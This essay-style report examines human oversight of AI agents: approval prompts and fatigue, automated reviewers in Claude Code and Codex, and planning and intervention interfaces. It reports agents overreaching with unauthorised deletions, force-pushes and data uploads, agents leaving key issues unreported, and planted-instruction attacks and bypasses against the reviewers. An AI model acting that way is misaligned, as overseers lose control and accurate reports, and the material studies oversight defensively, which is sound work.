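The half minute the bookkeeper spends on a prompt costs $0.50. If she catches 13.6% of wrong payments, a prompt for an ordinary payment is barely worth that, and if she catches only 5%, it costs twice as much as it saves. She might well click through in two seconds, which would cost only about three cents. The prompt would then save more than it costs, even though 95% of the wrong payments would still go out.

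An approval prompt that catches only 5% of errors barely reduces the expected loss. With no prompt, that loss is $5.00 per payment, or $2,500 a month on 500 payments. With the prompt, it is $2,375 a month. The bookkeeper still needs a check on the assistant's payments, but a better one, such as software that compares each account number with the supplier's earlier bills, or a bank that refuses unknown payees.

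A hospital clerk who spends half a minute on each payment would reach her fiftieth prompt in 25 minutes. The bookkeeper handles about 25 payments per working day, so she would take two days. The study covered only single sessions, so it is unknown whether a night's sleep restores her attention.

### Habituation, complacency and sensible skimming

Habituation means that people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues review research which found that people accept consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate, and that few pay attention to the permission screens shown when they install an app. Studies of browser warnings suggest that design can strongly affect how people respond.

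Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it usually works. It depends on the machine's record rather than on how its messages look. Redesigning the invoice assistant's prompt might therefore reduce habituation, but it would do little to get a bookkeeper to check again if they stopped because the last 300 payments were correct.

Some of this inattention is a reasonable use of time. If the AI is 99% accurate, the bookkeeper has to spend 50 minutes reading about 100 prompts to find one wrong payment. If she reconciles the accounts every week and can reverse most mistakes then, she loses little by skimming. Skimming is dangerous when a forged invoice arrives, because the money is gone by the time she reconciles the accounts.

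Developers describe both skimming approval requests and paying selective attention to them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

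People may well overstate how careful they are in such a survey. But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. If that is true, a dangerous request is more likely to get attention than a routine one, provided the user can recognise it at a glance. Most of Anthropic's testers did not recognise the dangerous command they were shown, even though the danger was clear.

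Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

### Fewer prompts

There is little evidence that people read approval prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, although cutting the number is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue. In Yan's experiment, one group saw prompts for all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model had already approved the eight actions it considered safe, leaving ten prompts that included all seven actions outside the task. The first group approved those seven 40.3% of the time, and the second 46.1%. The session took only about 11 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who answer prompts all day.

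A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also didn't reliably save time, counting the time they spent on the rules.

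Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions to later prompts, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, so the later prompt seemed a formality. The experiment can't confirm this, and Yan added some members of this group later without random assignment.

Li and colleagues take a more promising approach, with software that offers standing permissions with visible limits, such as searching within one folder, and asks again when the agent goes outside them. In their user study, participants chose these permissions in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary "always allow". Existing permissions then covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls. In the replayed sessions, the software detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond the original approval.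 For the bookkeeper, a similar permission might cover payments of up to £200 a month to the electricity company's usual account. The assistant would ask again if the account changed or the payments exceeded that limit.

Fewer prompts clearly save time, whether or not people read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with an automated reviewer than under the old default.

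### Clearer consequences

There is stronger evidence for giving people better information. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt, 20 to each. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, including cases like the report.csv email. Each version in the table adds something to the one above it, except the last, which rearranges the same facts.

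| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

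In the invoice example, the last version tells the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also shows her original instruction but doesn't point out the conflict. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final improvement, between the version with the log and the one that states the consequence, might be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. These two versions did equally badly on violations that depended on several linked steps, with participants approving 7 of 30 under each version.

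The clearer prompt also took participants about twice as long as the short description, and they rated the work as considerably more demanding. They refused 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8% with the short description. For an ordinary $500 payment, catching more errors would save about $1.54 on average, but the extra reading would cost $0.28 and the extra wrong refusals, at $30 each in late fees, would cost another $1.73, so the short prompt would be the better choice. For a supplier with new bank details, catching more errors would be worth about $154, far more than the added costs.

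These refusal rates come from an experiment where half the requests were harmful, so a bookkeeper would probably refuse a smaller share of both harmful and harmless requests. A designer could still reasonably save the detailed version for risky actions. The statement of consequences also needs to come from a record kept outside the agent, since an agent misled by a planted instruction may describe its action as harmless.

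### Grouped decisions

An assistant can also ask for approval of several actions at once. The main evidence that this helps is that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. This evidence is weak because disagreeing with a plan is different from spotting a dangerous step in it.

The bookkeeper could review the day's 25 payments on one screen, with any changed bank details at the top. She could compare the payments, which is difficult with separate prompts, and two bills from the same supplier would stand out. But one careless click would release all 25. None of the experiments described here tests whether people catch more errors in a list like this.

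Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than once at the end. Setting rules for whole categories in advance is another way to group decisions, but it worked badly in Yan's experiment. A bookkeeper can at least check the specific payments on a list of today's payments, but to set a rule about "spending money" she has to judge payments she hasn't seen.

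### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. A product might first ask users for their own answer, or ask them why the AI could be wrong. The best-known test of the idea with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises this research as finding that forcing people to think reduced their overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

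Cognitive forcing doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who received AI recommendations when judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Most studies of cognitive forcing also concern advice on single decisions, so they don't show whether forcing would still work on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

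User satisfaction affects safety because an annoyed user can often switch the prompts off. A design that doubles the bookkeeper's catch rate is useless if she responds by choosing "always allow". Forcing therefore suits rare, expensive actions best. When a supplier's bank details change, the assistant could ask her to enter the account number from the last bill she paid before it shows her the new one. If this takes an extra half minute, it costs $0.50. At a 10% error rate and a $5,000 loss per error, the check would pay for itself if it caught one more of every thousand wrong payments.

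## Automated reviewers in place of approval prompts

Making people think before they answer suits a few important decisions, but a coding agent may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. In March 2026, Anthropic released a feature in Claude Code called auto mode, which uses a second AI model to answer most of these requests. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes auto mode as a middle path between approval prompts, which keep people from starting a large task and walking away, and skipping permission checks altogether.

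### One upload in two products

Suppose the hospital's developer asks her agent to find out why the invoice import keeps failing and to share an error report with a colleague. The agent reads the script, fixes it and writes the report. It tries to upload the report to an internal drive, but the upload fails, so it decides to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic describes a very similar case among its own staff.

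According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Next, with a few exceptions, it lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer. The agent can therefore correct the script and write the report without review, but the reviewer must approve both the upload and the publication.

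The reviewer receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and withholds tool results because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. At launch, the reviewer first made a quick decision to allow or block, and reasoned through the case only if that decision was to block.

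The reviewer refuses here because sending private data outside belongs to a category it may never approve, so the developer would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She can overturn other refusals by asking for that exact action. After a refusal, Claude either looks for a safer route or asks her what to do. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to showing her approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question. When auto mode launched, Claude Code ended scheduled runs that reached this limit, since there was nobody to ask. Now it skips the refused action and continues the run.

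In Codex, the sandbox determines what needs review. The agent can correct the script and write the report inside the project folder, but the sandbox gives it no network access, so it must ask before uploading anything. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this request goes to a reviewer agent instead of the user. The reviewer receives more than Claude Code's does, including the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything.

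If Codex's reviewer refuses an action, it returns its reasons, and Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can approve the exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, and under some policies she can't overrule the reviewer.

Both companies had to decide how much context to give the reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results, so if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, since the reviewer got worse at catching overreach when it was given that material. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked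 things users had plainly asked for. Codex's reviewer can check where the job ID came from, but it has to read the same material that may have misled the agent.

### Wrong refusals and missed dangers

A false positive is a harmless action the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is an action it allows but should have blocked. The table shows Anthropic's pre-launch measurements of both, for the quick check alone and for the complete reviewer.

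| Test set | Quick check alone | Complete reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The slower second check removes most of the wrong refusals, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

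Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they aren't a random sample and leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the quick check and to choose what the reviewer should read, which may have made the result look better than it would on new cases.

The two percentages have different denominators, overreaching actions for one and harmless actions for the other. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The reviewer would stop about eight of them, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five in six refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would produce at least one refusal in about 10%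 of sessions with 26 harmless actions.

At the same rate, if wrong refusals were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries. Refusals that reach the limit of three in a row therefore almost always have a common cause, such as an agent that keeps trying something it shouldn't or a reviewer that doesn't know the company's systems. Reaching the limit of 20 in total is much weaker evidence of one, because wrong refusals alone would add up to 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions.

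### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

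Danger is often visible in the action itself, such as a mass deletion or a payment to a new account, but consent depends on what the user meant, which users rarely spell out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests four agent products on 500 harmless tasks, describes the resulting risk as one of authorisation, not capability. An agent can finish the task correctly and still do damage through a sensible-looking step that nobody authorised. If the bookkeeper says "get the Patel account up to date", she might want the assistant to record the bills, chase the missing ones or pay them all.

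Anthropic's current rules treat an action as unauthorised when there is such doubt. Anthropic tells users that "force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it. However, the reviewer finds prohibitions by rereading the conversation each time, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. The bookkeeper should therefore make "never pay Patel without asking me" a fixed rule that the software applies before the reviewer is involved, rather than leave it in the chat.

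*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, focusing on consent. The researchers wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files and code branches. Each request covered some items, while similar ones nearby belonged to someone else or were outside its scope. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

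| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that went to the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. That works for source code, but not when the folder holds live records, such as a list of running jobs. In these cases the agent used the tool it had and wasn't trying to get round the reviewer.

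Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% for the same model with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer relies on general signs of risk and doesn't check whether the user authorised each item. To check this, the reviewer would need information about the state of the system, most of which Anthropic's design withholds from it.

Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. They also tested one model in artificial settings in April 2026, ran each request once and used an AI judge, which agreed with a person on 44 of 50 actions. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more information about what a command would destroy. But some users do work among near-identical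 items every day. The bookkeeper, for example, has a dozen clients, several of whom probably have accounts with the same electricity company.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, also found that the situation strongly affects how often models overreach. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, had an AI model continue each one towards a situation that invites overreach, and tested three other companies' models. Overreach rates ranged from about 1% to 94%, and most of that variation came from the scenario, not the model. They used public sessions because vendors don't give independent evaluators access to records of real use, which is also why outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's launch test.

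A designer therefore can't assume that a published error rate will hold for her product. The next table applies both sets of results to the bookkeeper's ordinary $500 payments, 1% of which are wrong.

| Per payment | Errors as in Anthropic's launch test | Errors as in Ji and colleagues' reviewed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $4.15 | $1.49 |
| Cost of wrong refusals, at $30 in late fees each | $0.12 | $9.47 |
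| Cost if the bookkeeper checks every refused payment instead | Under $0.01 | $0.16 |

With the second set of error rates, a reviewer whose refusals are final would cost the bookkeeper far more than it saves. Coding agents handle refusals well because a task can usually be done in several ways, but there may be only one way to pay a bill. A payment product should send each refusal to a person immediately rather than after three in a row.

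### OpenAI's results

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Of the 720 actions that needed review in OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

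They also ran the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1%. They reasonably treat this as a measure of usability, but it is not evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. If the staff approved some requests by reflex, the reviewer was right to reject those.

The evidence on safety comes from invented cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that overreached. It also caught 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions, counting only three serious kinds. That figure falls to 90.2% when the count includes deleting and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. Invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed a much smaller share of invented leaks than of real overreach, though the two sets also contained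 different kinds of action.

The April reviewer used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI withdrew from Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). The published error rates may therefore apply to a reviewer that most users no longer have.

### Tests with attackers

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review seems to have done more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although that setting also restores the sandbox, which may account for some of the drop. OpenAI had released a new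 version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases during a two-week pilot with Anthropic. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. The reviewer also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests it hadn't just learned the examples.

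A score of zero in 720 doesn't make auto mode secure. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley relays an outside researcher's August 2026 report of bypassing it in most of a handful of runs. OpenAI's own testers have also misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

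Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm scoring 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

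These sessions had real consequences, unlike those in the experiment with paid testers. But auto mode was still optional, so users chose between the two arrangements instead of being assigned to one. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users who follow that advice do their riskiest work with manual approval.

That alone could produce the gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and in 1% of the rest, whichever mode the user chose. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto-mode sessions touched live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. A difference in users could have the same effect, for example if companies with strong safeguards of their own adopted auto mode early. The bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is, since people may give it longer tasks with more chances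 to go wrong.

Looking only at flagged sessions could also bias the comparison. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions for attempted actions that the reviewer blocked, the auto-mode group will contain many alarming but harmless sessions. Its share of harmful sessions would then be lower even if harm were equally common in both groups overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined, so chance is also hard to rule out. A better test would randomly assign users with no stated preference to one group or the other and count harm in all their sessions.

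### Steady attention

The best argument for an automated reviewer is that it doesn't get tired, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on.

An automated reviewer also often replaces very little human oversight. Claude Code suspends the broadest "always allow" rules when it enters auto mode, so commands that ran unchecked under manual approval now go to the reviewer. Some users had no checks at all. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files and found that this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review.

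Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. How much protection a user gains therefore depends on how she would otherwise have handled those requests. A developer who had switched off every check gains a lot, but the bookkeeper who looks up each changed account number probably loses some protection unless she keeps looking up the numbers for the payments that matter most.

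An automated reviewer's consistency also has a drawback. If the reviewer wrongly treats "update the supplier records" as permission to accept new bank details, it may make the same mistake for every customer who uses those words. A tired clerk misses different errors on different days, and a colleague may catch the next one.

### Shared blind spots

In both products, the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent, so the two may misunderstand the same things. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models that review code, cites earlier evidence that language models can favour outputs like their own. OpenAI found that as it cut its code reviewer's thinking budget, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Both findings are about code quality, so they don't show how often an agent and its reviewer get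 the same permission wrong.

Separating the two models' jobs helps somewhat. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's arguments from the reviewer, which removes one way for the agent's mistakes to mislead it.

For payments, however, the reviewer may need the same evidence that fooled the agent. Suppose a forged invoice gives a new account number for a regular supplier. If the reviewer receives only "pay this month's bills" and the payment details, it can't tell that the number has changed. If it also reads the invoice, it may find it as convincing as the agent did. Ordinary software, which doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, avoids both problems by comparing the number with the supplier's earlier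 bills.

The closest evidence outside coding is the group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the second model missed about one leak in six. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, but its published safety data cover only Claude Code.

### Refusals without reasons and approvals without a trace

A refusal in Claude Code usually names a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without explaining how the action broke it. The user can open a list of recent refusals, read the command and let Claude try again. But if most refusals are mistakes, as in the earlier calculation, she may get used to overruling them, which would recreate approval fatigue with fewer prompts. A useful refusal would give the bookkeeper a reason she could check in seconds, such as "this account number differs from the one on Patel's last six bills".

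Claude Code lists the actions its reviewer refused, but the more serious mistakes are among those it allowed. Approval prompts give even a careless user some idea of what her agent has been doing, whereas with a reviewer she may see only the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer could inspect every line of the corrected import script without learning that the agent had also sent a file to an outside service.

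Agents don't reliably report this information unprompted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes five research tasks in which Codex didn't report the key issues the user needed to verify. It reported them once the researchers added software that made it review its own unclear choices, changes of plan and conclusions. Five cases chosen to demonstrate a tool can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that disclosure improves when designers build it in.

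Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default, but the bookkeeper won't search through transcripts covering 500 payments. She might read a short daily list of payments that the reviewer allowed despite a new payee, an unusual amount or a vague instruction, if the list arrives while the bank can still recall the payments.

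## Plans, interruption and undo

A daily list of payments helps the bookkeeper only if she can still do something about the ones she objects to. An assistant that doesn't ask before each action can still let her agree on a plan before it starts, watch its progress, step in, inspect the result and reverse what went wrong. The easier a mistake is to reverse, the less it matters if she misses it earlier.

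### Agreeing a plan

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), the software first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then drafts a plan, listing the steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps, comment on them or ask for a new draft, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. If the work goes off course and needs a new plan, she must approve that as well.

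A plan can be worth editing even when the request is clear. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, someone asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the AI plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, they can change that step. The researchers considered writing plans as computer programs, which are more flexible, but chose sentences because users can read them.

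Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside the document where they keep their project notes. The user can assign each step to herself or to the agent. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it waits for her. She can run the whole plan or one step at a time, remove irrelevant papers from a step's results, and run the step again. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

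Sixteen researchers, mostly PhD students in computer science, tried Cocoa on unfinished questions from their own projects and also used an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 34% of the session reading output and 15% improving it with Cocoa, compared with 54% and 3% with the chat.

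These results show that people will correct an agent's work in progress if the product makes it easy. The study didn't measure the quality of the finished work, so it's unclear whether the corrections improved it. Cocoa also differed from the chat in several ways, so the benefit may have come from editable results or step-by-step running rather than the plan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat with an editable plan would have been a useful comparison.

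Participants using Cocoa edited about a third of the 86 steps they ran. In the lab, most gave every step to the agent because they were curious about what it could do or short of time. Seven then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and strategic decisions. A user's first session is a poor guide to how they will want to divide the work, so a product should make the division easy to change.

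### What a plan cannot reveal

The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that users scrutinise plans, but a plan describes work on material the agent hasn't seen yet. A plan for this month's bills might be to collect the invoices, match them to orders and pay those that match. The bookkeeper can tell from this that nobody will check for disputes, but not that Patel's latest invoice has a new account number, because nobody has opened it. Her approval of the plan therefore shouldn't count as approval of that payment.

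Many choices appear only once an agent starts work, as a test of Magentic-UI shows. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price.

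The aquarium's prices also varied by day. The three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent could not have put this choice in its plan without first looking up the prices.

People also change their minds when they see results. One Cocoa user reran a paper search to cover their preferred venues, then changed the later steps. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest short, partial plans for open-ended work such as brainstorming and full plans for predictable work such as literature reviews. By that standard, a full plan suits a monthly payment run, but planning only the next step or two would work better for investigating why a client's accounts don't balance.

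Earlier work by He and others also suggests that involving users in planning isn't enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite its finding that this didn't help users trust an agent appropriately. According to Feng and colleagues, involving users while the agent worked did improve its performance, but it also put a high mental load on them.

### Watching the work

An agent's run often lasts a few minutes, which makes it awkward to supervise. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Most couldn't predict how long a run would take, and one said it could be five seconds or an hour. Ten often watched for errors, but this mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

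The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the running agent. Another AI model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the user never specified, along with ideas they might explore. The user can discuss these in the panel and draft their next instruction, but the panel can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without, either building small web tools or generating videos.

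| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Made progress during the wait (median, out of 7) | 2 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Staying on the agent's tab isn't always better, since a bookkeeper could use a one-minute wait to answer a client's email. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, when they could stop or redirect it, and this result matters more for control. However, Pu and colleagues didn't count the errors that people caught or missed. Each person used the panel for only about 15 minutes, and five said they were interested partly because it was new.

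The extra mental demand came partly from suggestions about steps too far ahead. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop when new suggestions kept arriving. Another, a designer who didn't code, didn't need questions about the program's algorithm but wanted to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts. A display should therefore show the decisions its user would want to make herself.

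Showing users everything the model writes is not a good alternative. A reasoning trace, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, can be very long. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernandes and others, which found that verbose traces can worsen people's performance and leave them poor judges of how well they did. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants who read traces accompanying answers to questions rated the long ones from the reasoning model R1 as the hardest to interpret and the most mentally demanding. These ratings are opinions about question answering, so they are weaker evidence about supervising an agent.

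A countdown would make waiting easier, but a reliable one may not be possible. Pu's team tried to predict wait times from the prompt and other early signs, but the model's estimates were inaccurate and usually too long. Until predictions improve, a product can show how much time has passed and alert the user when the agent finishes or gets stuck.

### What a status display should show

These failures suggest displaying the actions taken, the departures from the plan and the decisions waiting for the user. For the invoice assistant, the display might look like this.

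| Part of the display | Example | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 18 payments sent, 17 confirmed by the bank | An action that failed although the agent reported success |
| Departures from the plan | Invoice 4417 has no order, so the assistant matched it by amount | An assumption that nobody approved |
| Decisions pending | Patel's account number has changed, and the payment is on hold | A task that looks busy but is waiting for an answer |

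The confirmations should come from the bank, because an agent's record of its own actions can be wrong. In another Magentic-UI task, a user ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart held only two. A shorter or better-written summary of the same log would have repeated the mistake.

Magentic-UI has a progress bar that counts completed steps. It helps users judge how much of the work is done, but it can be three-quarters full when the only step left is the one that transfers money. Some participants also wanted to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. An invoice assistant could highlight changes to a payee, amount or date and leave out changes to the order in which it opens emails.

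A yes-or-no choice is often too narrow for pending decisions. Four of the 12 participants wanted to propose another option when the agent called them back. The bookkeeper who sees Patel's new account number may want to pay the old account, phone the supplier or leave the bill until next week. Two participants also asked the system to group its questions into one interruption, which would suit anyone who has left to do other work.

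### Stopping, correcting and exploring

Herrmann uses "intervenability" to mean a system's support for temporary changes by its users, after which it returns to its normal behaviour. An emergency stop instead shuts the system down and may require an awkward restart. Some truck drivers switch off automatic braking near motorway entrances, where cars merging in front can trigger it needlessly, and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time and signals when it is active again.

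He ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. Stopping is the easiest, since the user only has to decide when the system should resume. Correcting takes more effort, and a user who changes the data or rule behind a decision, rather than just the decision, has to anticipate the effects. Exploring means changing something to see how the system responds, so the user also has to observe the outcome and adjust.

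The bookkeeper could use all three in one afternoon. She stops the payment run when a client phones to say he is short of cash, and corrects it by moving his largest bill to next week. Then, to explore whether the assistant could safely pay bills of up to £500 without asking, she has it list what it would have paid last month under that limit. This last request must not move any money. In a similar example from Herrmann, the operator of an industrial plant raises the threshold for a pump alarm and checks whether past alarms that proved correct would still have sounded.

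Each control also needs to show how long its effect lasts. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for adding more water. If the change applies to every cup instead of just one, the next person gets coffee made to someone else's taste. At the hospital, several clerks may share an assistant, so a correction should have a clear label such as "this bill", "this run" or "from now on".

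Herrmann derived his ranking from a theory of how people plan actions and has not tested it in experiments. His examples are mostly vehicles, machines and warehouses, and he notes that no complete interface of this kind exists yet. Still, users of software agents do intervene, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers.

### What the agent must leave behind

Stopping an agent halfway through an action can cause a new error. Suppose the bookkeeper presses stop after the assistant has sent a payment instruction but before the bank has replied. If she assumes the payment failed and makes it herself, the supplier gets paid twice. The software should mark the payment as "outcome unknown" and check with the bank before anyone tries again. It can also give each payment a unique reference, which banks that support this will use to ignore a repeated instruction. The reference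 protects against a second attempt by the assistant, but not against a payment the bookkeeper enters by hand.

Herrmann argues that a person who intervenes shouldn't have to remember the system's earlier state, and that she should always be able to see who is in control. For the invoice assistant, that requires a short handover record containing:

- the payments the bank has confirmed, and any whose outcome is unknown
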